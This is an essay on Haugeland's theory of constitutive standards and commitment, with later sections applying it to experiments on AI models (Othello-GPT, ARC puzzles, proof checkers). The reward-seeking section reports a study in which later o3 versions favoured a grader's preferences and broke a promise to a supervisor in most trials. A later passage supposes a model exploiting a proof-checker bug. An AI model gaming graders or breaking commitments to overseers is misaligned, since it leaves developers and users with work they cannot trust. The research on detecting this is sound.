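Haugeland distinguishes and names four things that a phrase like "the constitutive rules of chess" can refer to. Constitutive regulations specify what the players may, must and must not do, for example that they must take turns. Constitutive standards apply to everything in the game, including things no player does. They determine how the pieces start, what a rook is and which positions can follow which. If a black pawn vanished whenever nobody was looking, no player would have broken a regulation, but the game would no longer accord with the standards of chess.

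Constitutive skill is the ability to tell whether what happens accords with the standards. A player who sees that a bishop has left its diagonal is using this skill, even if she could not write out the rule. Finally, constitutive commitment is a determination to insist on the standards. Haugeland thinks it is the most basic of the four, and that the others would have no effect without it.

Players also need mundane skills, which let them recognise the pieces, move them and deal with their opponents. The two sorts of skill depend on each other. To tell that a bishop has moved illegally, a player must be able to recognise it as a bishop. And there would be no bishops to recognise if chess had no standards, or if nobody could apply them.

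Haugeland's standards, unlike regulations, can apply outside games. People can't sensibly give orders to a deer or an electron, but they can hold that certain things cannot happen to deer or electrons, and treat an apparent exception as a sign that something has gone wrong. Haugeland calls constituting something "letting be". Roughly, the standards let people encounter an animal as a deer, and so be right or wrong about it. He doesn't mean that people create deer by adopting standards, or that a deer is some other object that counts as a deer. Searle's "counts as" formula requires an X to begin with, so it can't explain how people come to deal with any objects at all.

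### An animal that looks like a deer and then like a cow

*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a paper by the philosopher Henry Jackman, gives an example of how this works. Suppose a walker sees a brown animal on a distant hillside and takes it for a deer. She walks towards it without losing sight of it, and from twenty metres away she sees a cow.

Someone who could only sort animals by how they look would have no reason to think she had made a mistake if she found a deer at ten o'clock and a cow at a quarter past. In Haugeland's view, no two mundane findings conflict in themselves. Someone who finds a tadpole in a tank in April and a frog there in June need not withdraw either finding, because tadpoles turn into frogs.

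But deer do not turn into cows, and the walker's two findings conflict only because she holds them to that standard. She needs constitutive skill to notice that the findings break it. She must then give up at least one of them, so she looks at the animal from the other side, hears it moo and sees the farmer's tag in its ear. These findings all fit a cow. As Haugeland puts it, they "gang up on" the single finding of a deer, and she concludes that she was wrong at ten o'clock.

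This is an answer to the disjunction problem. A crude causal theory implies that the walker was right the first time, since her word "deer" would apply to anything that makes her say it, including distant cows. But if "deer" meant "deer or distant cow", an animal could stop being a deer without changing, just because someone walked up to it. The walker doesn't allow this. She expects an animal that was a deer at ten o'clock to still be one at a quarter past, however far away she is, and this expectation is part of what makes her word stand for deer.

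The same reasoning helps explain why her finding was about the animal rather than the image in her eye. In "Objective Perception", Haugeland holds that a perception is of whatever "the constitutive standards govern". No standard forbids a deer-shaped image from changing into a cow-shaped one, since images change all the time. The standard concerns animals, so when something goes wrong, the walker checks the animal. A chess player who suspects that she has mistaken a rook for a bishop looks at the piece again rather than asking what pattern it made on her retina. The sorter has no comparable way to make its lamp respond to illegal castling rather than to an attack near the rook. Its lamp lights or stays dark each time, and no combination of these results could lead it to check anything.

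The standard about deer and cows does not determine which finding the walker should withdraw. She cannot just go with the majority, because ten glances from the same distant path could all be wrong for the same reason. She trusts the later findings because she knows that distance makes animals harder to tell apart. Correcting a mistake therefore takes more than a single standard, and the walker relies on a good deal of other knowledge about animals and eyesight.

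It is less clear that Haugeland has answered Kripke's sceptic, who could ask what makes "deer do not turn into cows" the walker's standard. She might instead have been following a standard that allows an exception she has never met. Haugeland could reply that she grasps the standard through a skill rather than by interpreting a sentence. But she has used the skill only a finite number of times, and those uses also fit more than one standard. Haugeland explains how findings can correct each other once people have standards, but he assumes that their skills already apply one standard rather than another.

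### Results that the standards exclude

The standards of a game like chess rule out many positions that a player could easily recognise. Suppose she looks across the room at someone else's board and sees that White has all eight pawns and two bishops, both on light squares. This position is impossible under the rules, because White starts with one bishop on each colour, bishops always stay on squares of the same colour, and White can get another bishop only by promoting a pawn. Either she has misread the board or someone has made an illegal move.

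Positions like this lie in what Haugeland calls the excluded zone, which contains everything conceivable but not possible in a domain. Something is conceivable when people could recognise it with their mundane skills if it occurred, and possible when it would accord with the standards.

This one exclusion rules out 992 of the 2,016 pairs of squares that the two bishops could occupy, because in those pairs both squares are the same colour. Suppose that the bishops are on opposite colours, but the player has mistaken the position of one and is equally likely to think it is on any of the other 62 squares (ignoring the other pieces). For 31 of those squares, the two bishops would seem to be on the same colour, so the rule would expose her mistake half the time. Other rules would expose some of her other mistakes. If chess allowed every arrangement of the pieces, none of her mistakes could be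 exposed in this way.

This is why Haugeland says that the standards of every domain must exclude most of what people could conceivably find, and that this excluded zone must in fact be empty. Illegal chess moves do occur, but players keep the zone more or less empty by taking them back. If deer regularly turned into cows, however, people could not stop them, and the standard would be useless for telling mistaken sightings from correct ones.

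People therefore discover something about the world when they find a set of standards that works. Haugeland calls this disclosure, to distinguish it from the ordinary discoveries that the standards then make possible, such as the discovery that an animal is a cow. Even chess depends on the world in a small way, because the game would be unplayable if the pieces did not stay where players put them. By contrast, the town that greets people by ear-tugging relies only on its own habits.

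### Commitment and resilience

The walker could also have resolved her conflict by deciding that this deer had turned into a cow. If she always dropped her standards as soon as a finding conflicted with them, she would never discover a mistake. Haugeland says that if people revise their skills "casually, at the first sign of trouble", they exclude nothing, and testing is a farce. He therefore requires both sorts of skill to be resilient, so that people don't revise either sort as soon as it conflicts with the other.

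When something appears to violate the standards, a person committed to them first checks the findings. If the findings hold up, she looks for a flaw in the skills or instruments that produced them. She may also look for something everyone has missed. She considers giving up the standards only after all this has failed.

Physicists faced a conflict of this kind over beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus emits an electron. Each nucleus of a given kind should release the same amount of energy, but careful measurements in the 1920s confirmed that the electrons came out with a wide range of energies. The results were a problem only because physicists insisted that energy is never lost. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up that principle for individual decays. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle was carrying off the missing energy, and in 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines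 announced that they had detected the particle, now called the neutrino.

Pauli's proposal was good, but at the time it could have looked like an excuse. The astrologers also saved their principles, by redefining floods. But Pauli's particle had to have definite properties, and experimenters could look for it elsewhere. People who commit to one standard must therefore commit to many others, or they can always protect the one they care about by relaxing the rest.

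In the interview, Haugeland describes two kinds of responsibility that scientists need. Ordinary responsibility is caring whether theory and observation agree, and working to resolve the conflict when they don't. The deeper kind is facing the possibility of giving the whole thing up when that work fails despite great effort. He thinks at least some people must sometimes be capable of this deeper responsibility for anyone's thoughts to be about things in their own right, rather than because someone else has given them a meaning.

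Haugeland asks more of a chess player than Reiland does. For Reiland, a player must accept the rules as in force, which she can do while planning to break them. Haugeland also requires her to refuse to tolerate violations, whoever or whatever causes them. He says this commitment is not an agreement to obey the rules under threat of rejection by other players. Someone who stops insisting on the standards has given up the game, even if nobody expels her.

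Huemer develops the point about resilience in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*. He argues that a rule-follower has to persist when she fails at the first attempt, correct herself when she notices a mistake, and care whether her behaviour matches other people's. She must also be able to tell whether a move that is proper within a practice is right in the situation, and break the rule if it isn't. One of his examples, inspired by the philosopher John Dupré, is a seventeenth-century English speaker who classifies whales as fish. Her contemporaries would have accepted this, but Huemer thinks she was still wrong in a sense.

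Whether she was wrong to call a whale a fish depends on which standards went with the word. If she and her contemporaries counted anything that lives in the sea and swims as a fish, then whales were fish, and later biologists gave the word a different meaning. But if they also held that no fish suckles its young, then her answer was mistaken, although nobody had noticed, and anyone who saw a whale suckling its calf would have had a conflict to resolve.

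Huemer also thinks that people are naturally inclined to adjust their behaviour to that of others, and that this holds a practice together. This inclination can work against resilience. When everyone else says that White may not castle, it would lead the player to give way, even though she has the rule right. But resilience can't just mean refusing to change. Engineers could easily build a sorter that ignored all new labels, but that would only keep its verdicts fixed, not hold them to the rules of chess.

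Haugeland says that the authority of a constitutive commitment comes only from the commitment itself. This stops the regress, because people need no further rule telling them to be committed. But the philosopher Bennett Helm objects that someone could respond to any criticism by announcing that he is committed to different rules, under which the pieces move in other ways. Helm concludes that people must also be answerable to each other.

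For chess this seems right. If Averbakh's own commitment had settled which rules applied to him, the castling rule he had in mind would have applied, and his objection would have been correct. He had to learn of his mistake from other people or from the Laws, because no position on the board conflicts with a mistaken belief about what is legal. The walker's case is different, because if she privately decided that deer turn into cows as people approach them, she would soon approach deer that did not.

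### Whether the standards themselves can be false

Jackman agrees that findings can correct each other in this way, but objects that Haugeland never allows them to correct the standards. In "Truth and Rule-Following", mundane findings can be incompatible only with other mundane findings. People use a constitutive skill to detect the conflict, but the skill itself never conflicts with a finding. Haugeland does say that people can revise their constitutive skills, but he adds that this is "to change the game itself".

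Jackman explains why this matters with an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose we discovered that all the things we call cats had always been robots. If being an animal is a constitutive standard for cats, then there have never been any cats. Most of us would probably say instead that cats exist and have turned out not to be animals. Similarly, when botanists found that the plants people call lilies do not form a single natural kind, nobody concluded that lilies did not exist.

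A case from physics seems to favour Jackman. In the early 1950s, physicists believed in two particles, the theta and the tau, which had the same mass and lifetime as far as anyone could tell. The theta decayed into two pions, which are lighter particles, and the tau into three. Under the conservation of parity, roughly the principle that the same laws govern a process and its mirror image, one kind of particle could not decay in both ways. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang suggested that the principle might not hold for decays like these, and within months Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues showed that it failed in beta decay. Physicists concluded that the theta and the tau were one particle, now called the kaon. They had been wrong about the standard and therefore about how many kinds of particle there were. It would be odd to say that they had stopped studying one set of objects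 and started studying another.

A defender of Haugeland could say that parity was never a constitutive standard, and that physicists kept the really basic ones, such as the conservation of energy. Perhaps so, but then he needs to say which standards are constitutive before any of them fail. If we wait and reclassify every standard that turns out to be false as an ordinary belief, then constitutive standards can never be false, but only because of how we use the word "constitutive".

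For Haugeland, objects have more power over the standards than Jackman's criticism suggests. A set of standards doesn't work just because people agree on it. It works only as long as their findings mostly fit together, and that depends on the objects. By not cooperating, he writes, "they have the power to bring it down", although they would then "annihilate themselves as what they are". This answers the charge that standards are mere conventions, since a convention about greetings could not collapse in this way. But it doesn't answer Jackman's main point. If the standards for cats collapsed, we would learn that thinking of things as cats does not work, and Jackman asks why we could not learn something about cats.

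Jackman compares Haugeland's thinkers to sailors on a leaky ship who can rearrange some planks but can't replace the core ones. If rearranging fails, they have to move to another ship. Followers of Aristotle's physics had standards for moving bodies that proved unworkable, so if those standards determined what they were talking about, as this view implies, they were talking about nothing. Yet they threw stones and watched them fall, as Galileo did, and it seems more natural to say that they were wrong about the stones.

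Jackman suggests that people who revise their standards may be correcting their idea of the game they have been playing all along. He thinks Haugeland's view is more plausible for actual games, but Averbakh seems to be a counterexample even there, since he was still playing the same game after learning what the rulebook says about castling. For deer and kaons, only the animals and particles themselves play the part of a rulebook.

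Haugeland's later papers on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, published posthumously in *Dasein Disclosed*, give objects a larger role in testing the standards they must meet. McManus explains in *Beholdenness to entities and the concept of 'Dasein'* that the later Haugeland describes two forms of self-criticism. Scientists whose results conflict with basic laws first recheck their procedures. If they find no fault, they must doubt the laws, even though these laws specify what mass, force and energy are. Experiments can therefore show that a whole understanding of what things are is not viable.

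McManus finds a difficulty in this. Haugeland himself says that a picture from a cloud chamber (a device that makes the tracks of particles visible) would reveal nothing without a great deal of accepted physics. So if a result undermines the physics, it also undermines the means of obtaining it. It is then unclear whether the experiment showed anything, or how the result could guide people towards a better theory. Haugeland acknowledged a related problem when he called it "difficult and vexing" to say how the objects of Newton's physics are related to those of Einstein's.

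The difficulty is serious if giving up one standard in a domain means giving up all of them. But physicists could measure the kaon's mass and lifetime without assuming that parity is conserved when it decays. Those results survived when physicists gave up the principle, and helped to show that the theta and the tau were the same particle. So findings can count against a standard as long as they don't depend on it. This saves Haugeland's claim that objects can force us to give up standards, but it makes the collapse less total than he describes, which brings him closer to Jackman.

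### Irrational beliefs

Haugeland also applies his account to beliefs. Davidson had argued that people can have beliefs only if those beliefs are largely rational, and Haugeland wrote in 1992 that a state must be rationally related to other mental states to join "the mental club". When someone seems to have irrational beliefs, he says, we should first try to explain the irrationality away, and if we can't, we should stop attributing those beliefs.

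Jackman objects that irrational beliefs would then be impossible. Haugeland accepts the corresponding claim about chess, where illegal moves are conceivable but not, strictly speaking, possible. The claim is much harder to accept for beliefs, because we often criticise people for being irrational, and nearly everyone has some inconsistent beliefs.

Joe the logician makes three claims about the sizes of London, Paris and St. Louis that can't all be true. We would first look for another explanation, since he may have misspoken or mixed up two cities. But if he stands by all three claims, we usually say that he has all three beliefs and ought to drop one, rather than that he lacks one of them.

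The obvious repair is to treat an irrational belief like Korsgaard's leaking house. A belief may be something we ought to assess by how well it fits the person's other beliefs, even if it doesn't fit them. This allows Joe to be irrational, but it weakens the tests Haugeland wanted. If an interpreter may attribute any amount of irrationality to Ella, they can defend any account of her beliefs, including that she mistook bullets for chocolates.

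It seems that rationality has to exclude some things without excluding every lapse. Huemer makes a similar observation about grammar: speakers can break some of the rules, but someone who ignored most of them would not count as speaking the language. If beliefs work like this, an interpreter should reject an account that makes Ella wildly irrational, but not one that gives her a few inconsistencies. This standard is looser than the one for deer, since even a single deer turning into a cow would be astonishing. Haugeland treats the two as the same kind of standard, and the comparison with chess probably made this look easier than it is.

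### Rouse's revision

Joseph Rouse, the philosopher of science who edited *Dasein Disclosed*, keeps Haugeland's idea that people must answer to the things they deal with, but does not think they need to begin with settled standards. In his view, the participants in a practice hold each other to account over something at issue between them. They continue to work out together what the issue is and what would count as dealing with it well, and both remain partly open.

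Rouse's account fits the case of the kaon. In 1956 physicists disagreed about whether parity was conserved, but they agreed that the way these particles decayed needed explaining. Rouse can say that they were arguing about the same particles throughout, because what was at issue had not changed. He can also say that people who discovered that cats were robots would be learning something about cats.

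Rouse connects this openness with another theme in Haugeland's work, that love is the mark of the human. An animal deals with things only in terms of what it needs from them, whereas a person can let something change her sense of what is possible, as people do when they love someone, and so treat it as more than a means of meeting needs she already had. This notion is wider than Haugeland's notion of being ready to give up a theory, because a person can learn from things in this way without any crisis.

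But if the standards are always partly open, it is harder to tell when people are avoiding a problem rather than learning from it. The astrologers could claim that they too are still working out what is at issue, and that they have learned something about floods. Rouse can point out that other people would object, and that a farmer with a dry field has a stake in what "flood" means. That helps only if the astrologers have to listen to the farmer. Haugeland's simpler answer is that the astrologers must say beforehand what they would not accept as a flood, and keep to that when the field stays dry.

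## What experiments show about standards and correlates in AI systems

Researchers who test a trained model can say beforehand which results would count against their view of it, as Haugeland asks of the astrologers. If an engineer claims that the sorter's lamp depends only on attacks on the king's squares, then adding or removing an attack on the rook should make no difference. If a tester puts a black bishop on b7 to attack the rook and the lamp lights, that one position refutes the claim, even if many ordinary games seemed to support it.

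A similar test can show whether a model's outputs follow the labeller's judgments or the rules themselves. If the clerk who labelled the positions misunderstood castling, the lamp can't match both the clerk and the Laws of Chess where the two disagree.

These tests can rule out guidance, because a standard isn't guiding a system whose outputs stay the same when the things the standard depends on change. They can't show on their own that the standard has any authority over the system. A lamp that lit for exactly the moves the Laws forbid would match the Laws, but we would still need a reason to say that it ought to match them.

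### Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight grid. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change to that player's colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, which a list of moves doesn't record.

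Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on such lists. Each square appeared as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication of which squares were neighbours. After 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. It could not simply have memorised the games, because another copy, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

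They then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a separate classifier trained to read a feature from a network's internal activity. The best probes misclassified the state of a square 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent when the network had random settings.

However, a probe may find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's internal activity until the probe's output changed for one square, then let the network continue. If the network was using this information, its predictions should now fit the altered board. They tried this on 1,000 positions that could arise in play and counted as errors both the legal moves the network missed and the illegal moves it predicted. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with the 2.68 expected if the intervention had no effect.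 On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

The arrangement of the discs determines whether an Othello move is legal. Changing the network's internal representation of the discs changed its predictions in the way the rules require, even for boards that could never have appeared in its training. This is much better evidence that the rules guide its predictions than a low error rate is.

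Linear probes had failed in the 2022 study, getting more than a fifth of the squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work when trained to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white, because the network encodes discs from the point of view of the player about to move. So when a probe fails, the researchers may have been looking for the wrong categories.

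### Enough of the board

A network might use the board to predict legal moves without having learned much else about it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by examining how trained networks learn something new. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that sorts games by their boards should extend what it learns about one such sequence to the others.

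The researchers randomly assigned 0 or 1 to each board, trained the network a little further on a few games labelled this way, and examined its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many random labellings. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello (the same type of network as Othello-GPT) scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Four other types of network got better at treating identical boards alike after training on Othello, but worse at telling different boards apart.

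The networks seem to have sorted games partly by which moves were legal next, since they treated two different boards more alike if both allowed the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. They concluded that the network often recovers "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

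In the same year, Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found much stronger evidence than before that such models learn the layout of the board. The two results are compatible, because a network can contain information about the board without using it to learn a new task.

The finding of Vafa and colleagues matters less to the question about standards than it may seem to. A chess arbiter ruling on castling needs to know whether an enemy piece attacks any square on the king's path, but can ignore most of the pawns. The Othello network receives the whole list of moves at every turn, so it too can work out just what it needs to judge which moves are legal now. A network that did this would have a limited grasp of Othello, but it would not be relying on a mere correlate of legality.

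Their experiment with planets is more worrying. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet. By Newton's law, this force depends on the two masses and the distance between planet and sun. They searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions, and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so it did not depend on distance. The network had learned to predict the planets' positions without learning anything it could reuse to predict the forces on them.

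### Right answers from unintended rules

Language models can also state the rule they are using, which the Othello networks could not. Researchers can compare these stated rules with the models' answers using the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. As with the pupil's number series, many rules fit the examples, but the designer had one in mind.

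In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues used 480 test cases from ConceptARC, a simpler set built around concepts such as inside and outside. They asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the new grid and the rule. In the main version of the test, the models received each colour as a digit.

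In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated it correctly. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit that stood for the colour, and deleting the first two. Gemini's rule fits all the examples but gave a wrong answer on the new grid. Another puzzle asks for the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often and take the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This happened to give the right answer.

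When o3 could also run computer code, it got 75.6 per cent of the grids right, slightly more than the 73 per cent people got right using pictures. But about 27 per cent of its correct grids came with a rule that was unintended or inconsistent with the examples, compared with about 7 per cent for people. The comparison is rough, because the researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules people gave for correct grids, and people never saw the digits that misled Gemini. A model's stated rule may also differ from what produced its answer, although the grid matched the rule in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked.

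When the models had to work from pictures, accuracy instead understated how often they found the intended rule. Only 29.2 per cent of o3's grids were correct, but it stated the intended rule 40 per cent of the time. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8 and 23.5 per cent.

Beger and colleagues state that an unintended rule is not incorrect if it fits the examples. The digits were in the data, and nothing in the examples indicates that a solver should ignore them. "Remove the top and bottom objects" is the standard for the puzzle because its designers intended it. The study therefore measures how far models agree with people about which patterns matter, and a model could score badly without reasoning incorrectly.

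### Using one rule in several ways

A person who understands a rule can normally do more than produce the next answer. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five leading models from earlier in 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on five uses of the same ARC rule. The models had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether new examples follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

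On 400 public puzzles, the models produced the correct grid 63 to 89 per cent of the time, but passed all five of the other tests on 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five 1 to 8 per cent of the time. Part of the drop comes from requiring five passes instead of one, since a model with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time.

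The results are more telling for puzzles where a model had written a program that handled all the original examples correctly. When the model then gave a wrong answer on one of the other tests, that answer matched its own program only 21 per cent of the time on the public puzzles. So in most of these mistakes, the model contradicted the right rule it had stated, rather than consistently applying a slightly different one. But each question was asked in a new conversation, so the model could not consult its program, and the study doesn't show whether it would have corrected itself if it could. People who know a rule also misapply it, and the study did not give these five tests to ordinary people.

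The models were worst at rejecting wrong examples that people had made. On the new puzzles, they accepted between 47 and 71 per cent of these. GPT-5.4, the best of them, had the 47 per cent rate, but it accepted none of the 64 wrong examples that came from a damaged version of the correct program. People's errors often come from a related but mistaken reading of the rule, or are hard to spot. Only someone who knows exactly what the rule depends on will judge them correctly, as with castling when the rook is under attack.

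Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested consistency in another way, by generating 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and giving them to publicly downloadable models. The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. If it had either grasped each rule fully or missed it completely, the two figures would be the same. If its successes had fallen at random across all the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1 per cent of puzzles. The model therefore seems to grasp many rules only in part.

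A small network that the researchers trained from scratch did much better with more examples of each rule. It solved all ten grids in 2 per cent of the puzzles with three examples and in 58 per cent with 24. The extra examples presumably ruled out shortcuts that fitted the first three, just as a few examples of castling with the rook under attack would make the sorter's shortcut fit the labels less well.

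Mondorf and colleagues also compared Qwen's internal activity on different puzzles. The activity was organised more by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring or moving them, than by concepts like inside and outside. That may be a good way to organise the puzzles. Unlike Li and colleagues in their Othello study, the researchers did not alter the activity to see whether the answers changed.

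### Changing the rule, and changing whose rule it is

Stout's contrast between a rational agent and a rusting piece of iron suggests another kind of experiment, in which researchers change the rule and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Beyond Instruction Following*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models rules for answering questions, then replaced each rule's conclusion with a wrong one. Under a rule about family relationships, for example, a father's brother might now be a cousin. The models were supposed to follow the altered rules anyway. GPT-4o's score on questions about families fell from 81 to 37.5 per cent, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 95 to 98.5 per cent. The more capable model was apparently less likely to follow a stated rule that contradicted what it had learned.

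Models may also have to choose between the wishes of different people, or between what people want and what training rewards. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. The grader has the same role as the sorter's clerk. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that aims for high scores will behave just like one that aims to do what they want.

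Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users'. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of Python code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents showed a model writing code in either style, so the copies had no examples to imitate. If the two copies then wrote code differently, the difference would show whose preference the model follows.

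The documents had to give the parties conflicting preferences, because in earlier trials that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that the other parties shared it.

The researchers applied this method to four successive versions of o3, saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against the users, OpenAI's leadership or an imaginary European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the results changed much less between versions.

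In one test of honesty, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then has to choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. When the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late version of o3 broke its promise 87 per cent of the time. When the two preferences were swapped, it broke its promise 9 per cent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the effect of the swap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

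Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, though on three of four tests it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. The evidence of a trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The researchers also had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the method worked reliably, so if it found nothing in a new model, it would be hard to know why.

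The late version of o3 does better than the sorter on Stout's test. It changed its behaviour after reading about what the grader rewards, whereas engineers can make the sorter's lamp track a new rule only by supplying new labels. But if a faulty grader rewarded broken code and the model wrote broken code to get the reward, the experiment would show only that the model had followed the grader. We would call the code a mistake because of what the developers and users wanted it for.

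### A Kripkean test of generalisation

All these tests are finite, so Kripke's sceptic can point out that a model which passes them may still be following something like quus. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, use this point to criticise how researchers evaluate language models. They argue that testing a model on unfamiliar cases doesn't solve the problem, because it only makes a finite record slightly longer. They propose testing for abstraction, which replaces particular values with variables, and recursion, which applies a procedure again to its own result. These two abilities let people go beyond the cases they have met.

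The main test of abstraction uses 214 pairs of school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Janet produces 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to produce the general formula, (a − b − c)d. It then applies its own formula to a problem with the same structure, about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is 205 × 17, or $3,485.

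Two versions of the Qwen3 model did almost equally well when they simply solved the new problems, with the larger scoring 91.6 per cent and the smaller 90.2 per cent. When they had to produce a formula and then apply it, the larger scored 86.9 per cent and the smaller 72 per cent, a difference that the ordinary test had not shown. The larger version found the correct formula for 191 problems and at first applied it correctly to 181 of them, but larger numbers led to more errors, and it applied the formula correctly to only 90 when the numbers were most extreme.

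To test recursion, Barman and colleagues gave the models a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write down every step. The larger Qwen3 got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 with 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of the 90 correct sums came with a correct record of the steps.

These tests are useful for checking whether a model can state a method and stick to it, although the authors tried them only on fairly old models. It is less clear that they test what Kripke was asking about. A formula is one more string of symbols, and the sceptic can ask what the model means by the minus sign. A person who ignores the prescribed steps and finds the sum in her own way has still added. Many people would also make a mistake in a 35-digit sum, and we don't conclude that they mean something other than addition. The authors allow for gradual decline due to limits such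 as memory, and argue that the sudden collapse they see in other experiments is different. But it is hard to tell which failures are due to such limits and which reveal a different rule, as it was with Smith's failure to carry.

Barman and colleagues also consider Kripke's own answer, which appeals to a community that keeps correcting its members. They object that a model under test faces only "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". That is true of a list of stored answers, but a machine can apply some standards to new cases.

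### Proof checkers

Proof checkers such as Lean check mathematical proofs written in a formal language. The kernel, a small part of the program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof or how they found it. A language model may have chosen a step because it resembles steps in other proofs, which is only a correlate of validity, but the kernel still rejects the step if it doesn't follow.

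The classification of finite simple groups is a severe test of this arrangement. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers, and the human proof that the list of them is complete runs to about 15,000 pages. The company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the proof in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026). Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced it in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

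When mathematicians accept a proof with a gap in it, the gap remains, because the rules of inference they already accept don't allow the step. Chess players, by contrast, can change the castling rule by agreeing on a different one. A checker that applies the mathematicians' rules of inference can therefore show that a whole community has been wrong about a proof.

A proof checker can't show that the formal theorem says what mathematicians meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0 is a theorem. Anyone who forgets this may prove something different from what they intended, and the kernel will still accept the proof. The programs that check answers to ARC puzzles have a similar weakness. Beger and colleagues found that some existing programs checked for a slightly different rule from the intended one, and had to test them all against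 known examples before using them.

A proof that passes also doesn't show what the model was aiming at. As long as the kernel accepts only valid proofs, a model that tries to prove theorems will behave the same as one that only tries to get the kernel to accept its work. They would behave differently if the kernel had a bug that let an invalid step through. Researchers could tell a model about such a bug and see whether the model used it.

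## Whether AI systems can be answerable to standards

Several philosophers argue that no present AI system can hold itself to a standard, however well it behaves, though they disagree about what is missing. Suppose researchers told a current model about a bug in Lean's kernel, and the model ignored the bug and went on looking for valid proofs. It would be natural to say that the model held itself to the rules of logic, but these philosophers would deny that it did.

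### Whether a system must care

In a 1979 essay on understanding natural language, Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He discussed a fable in which a snake kills a farmer's son and the farmer cuts off the snake's tail. When the farmer later offers to make peace, the snake replies that neither can forget what he has lost. Haugeland thought only a being that cares about its own life as a whole could see the point of such a story.

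*Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin 2025) applies this essay to the debate about large language models. On Lemelin's reading, care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible. Lemelin therefore criticises "additive" theories, on which engineers could presumably build a fluent system first and add care later.

Applied to answerability, the argument goes roughly as follows:

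1. A system is answerable for a claim only if it cares whether the claim is right.
2. It can care about that only if things matter to it.
3. Nothing matters to a language model.
4. So a language model is not answerable for anything it claims.

The first premise is too strong if it applies to each claim separately. An arbiter who thinks only about her fee can still get a castling ruling wrong. Haugeland could reply that caring about her fee gives her a reason to look at the board again.

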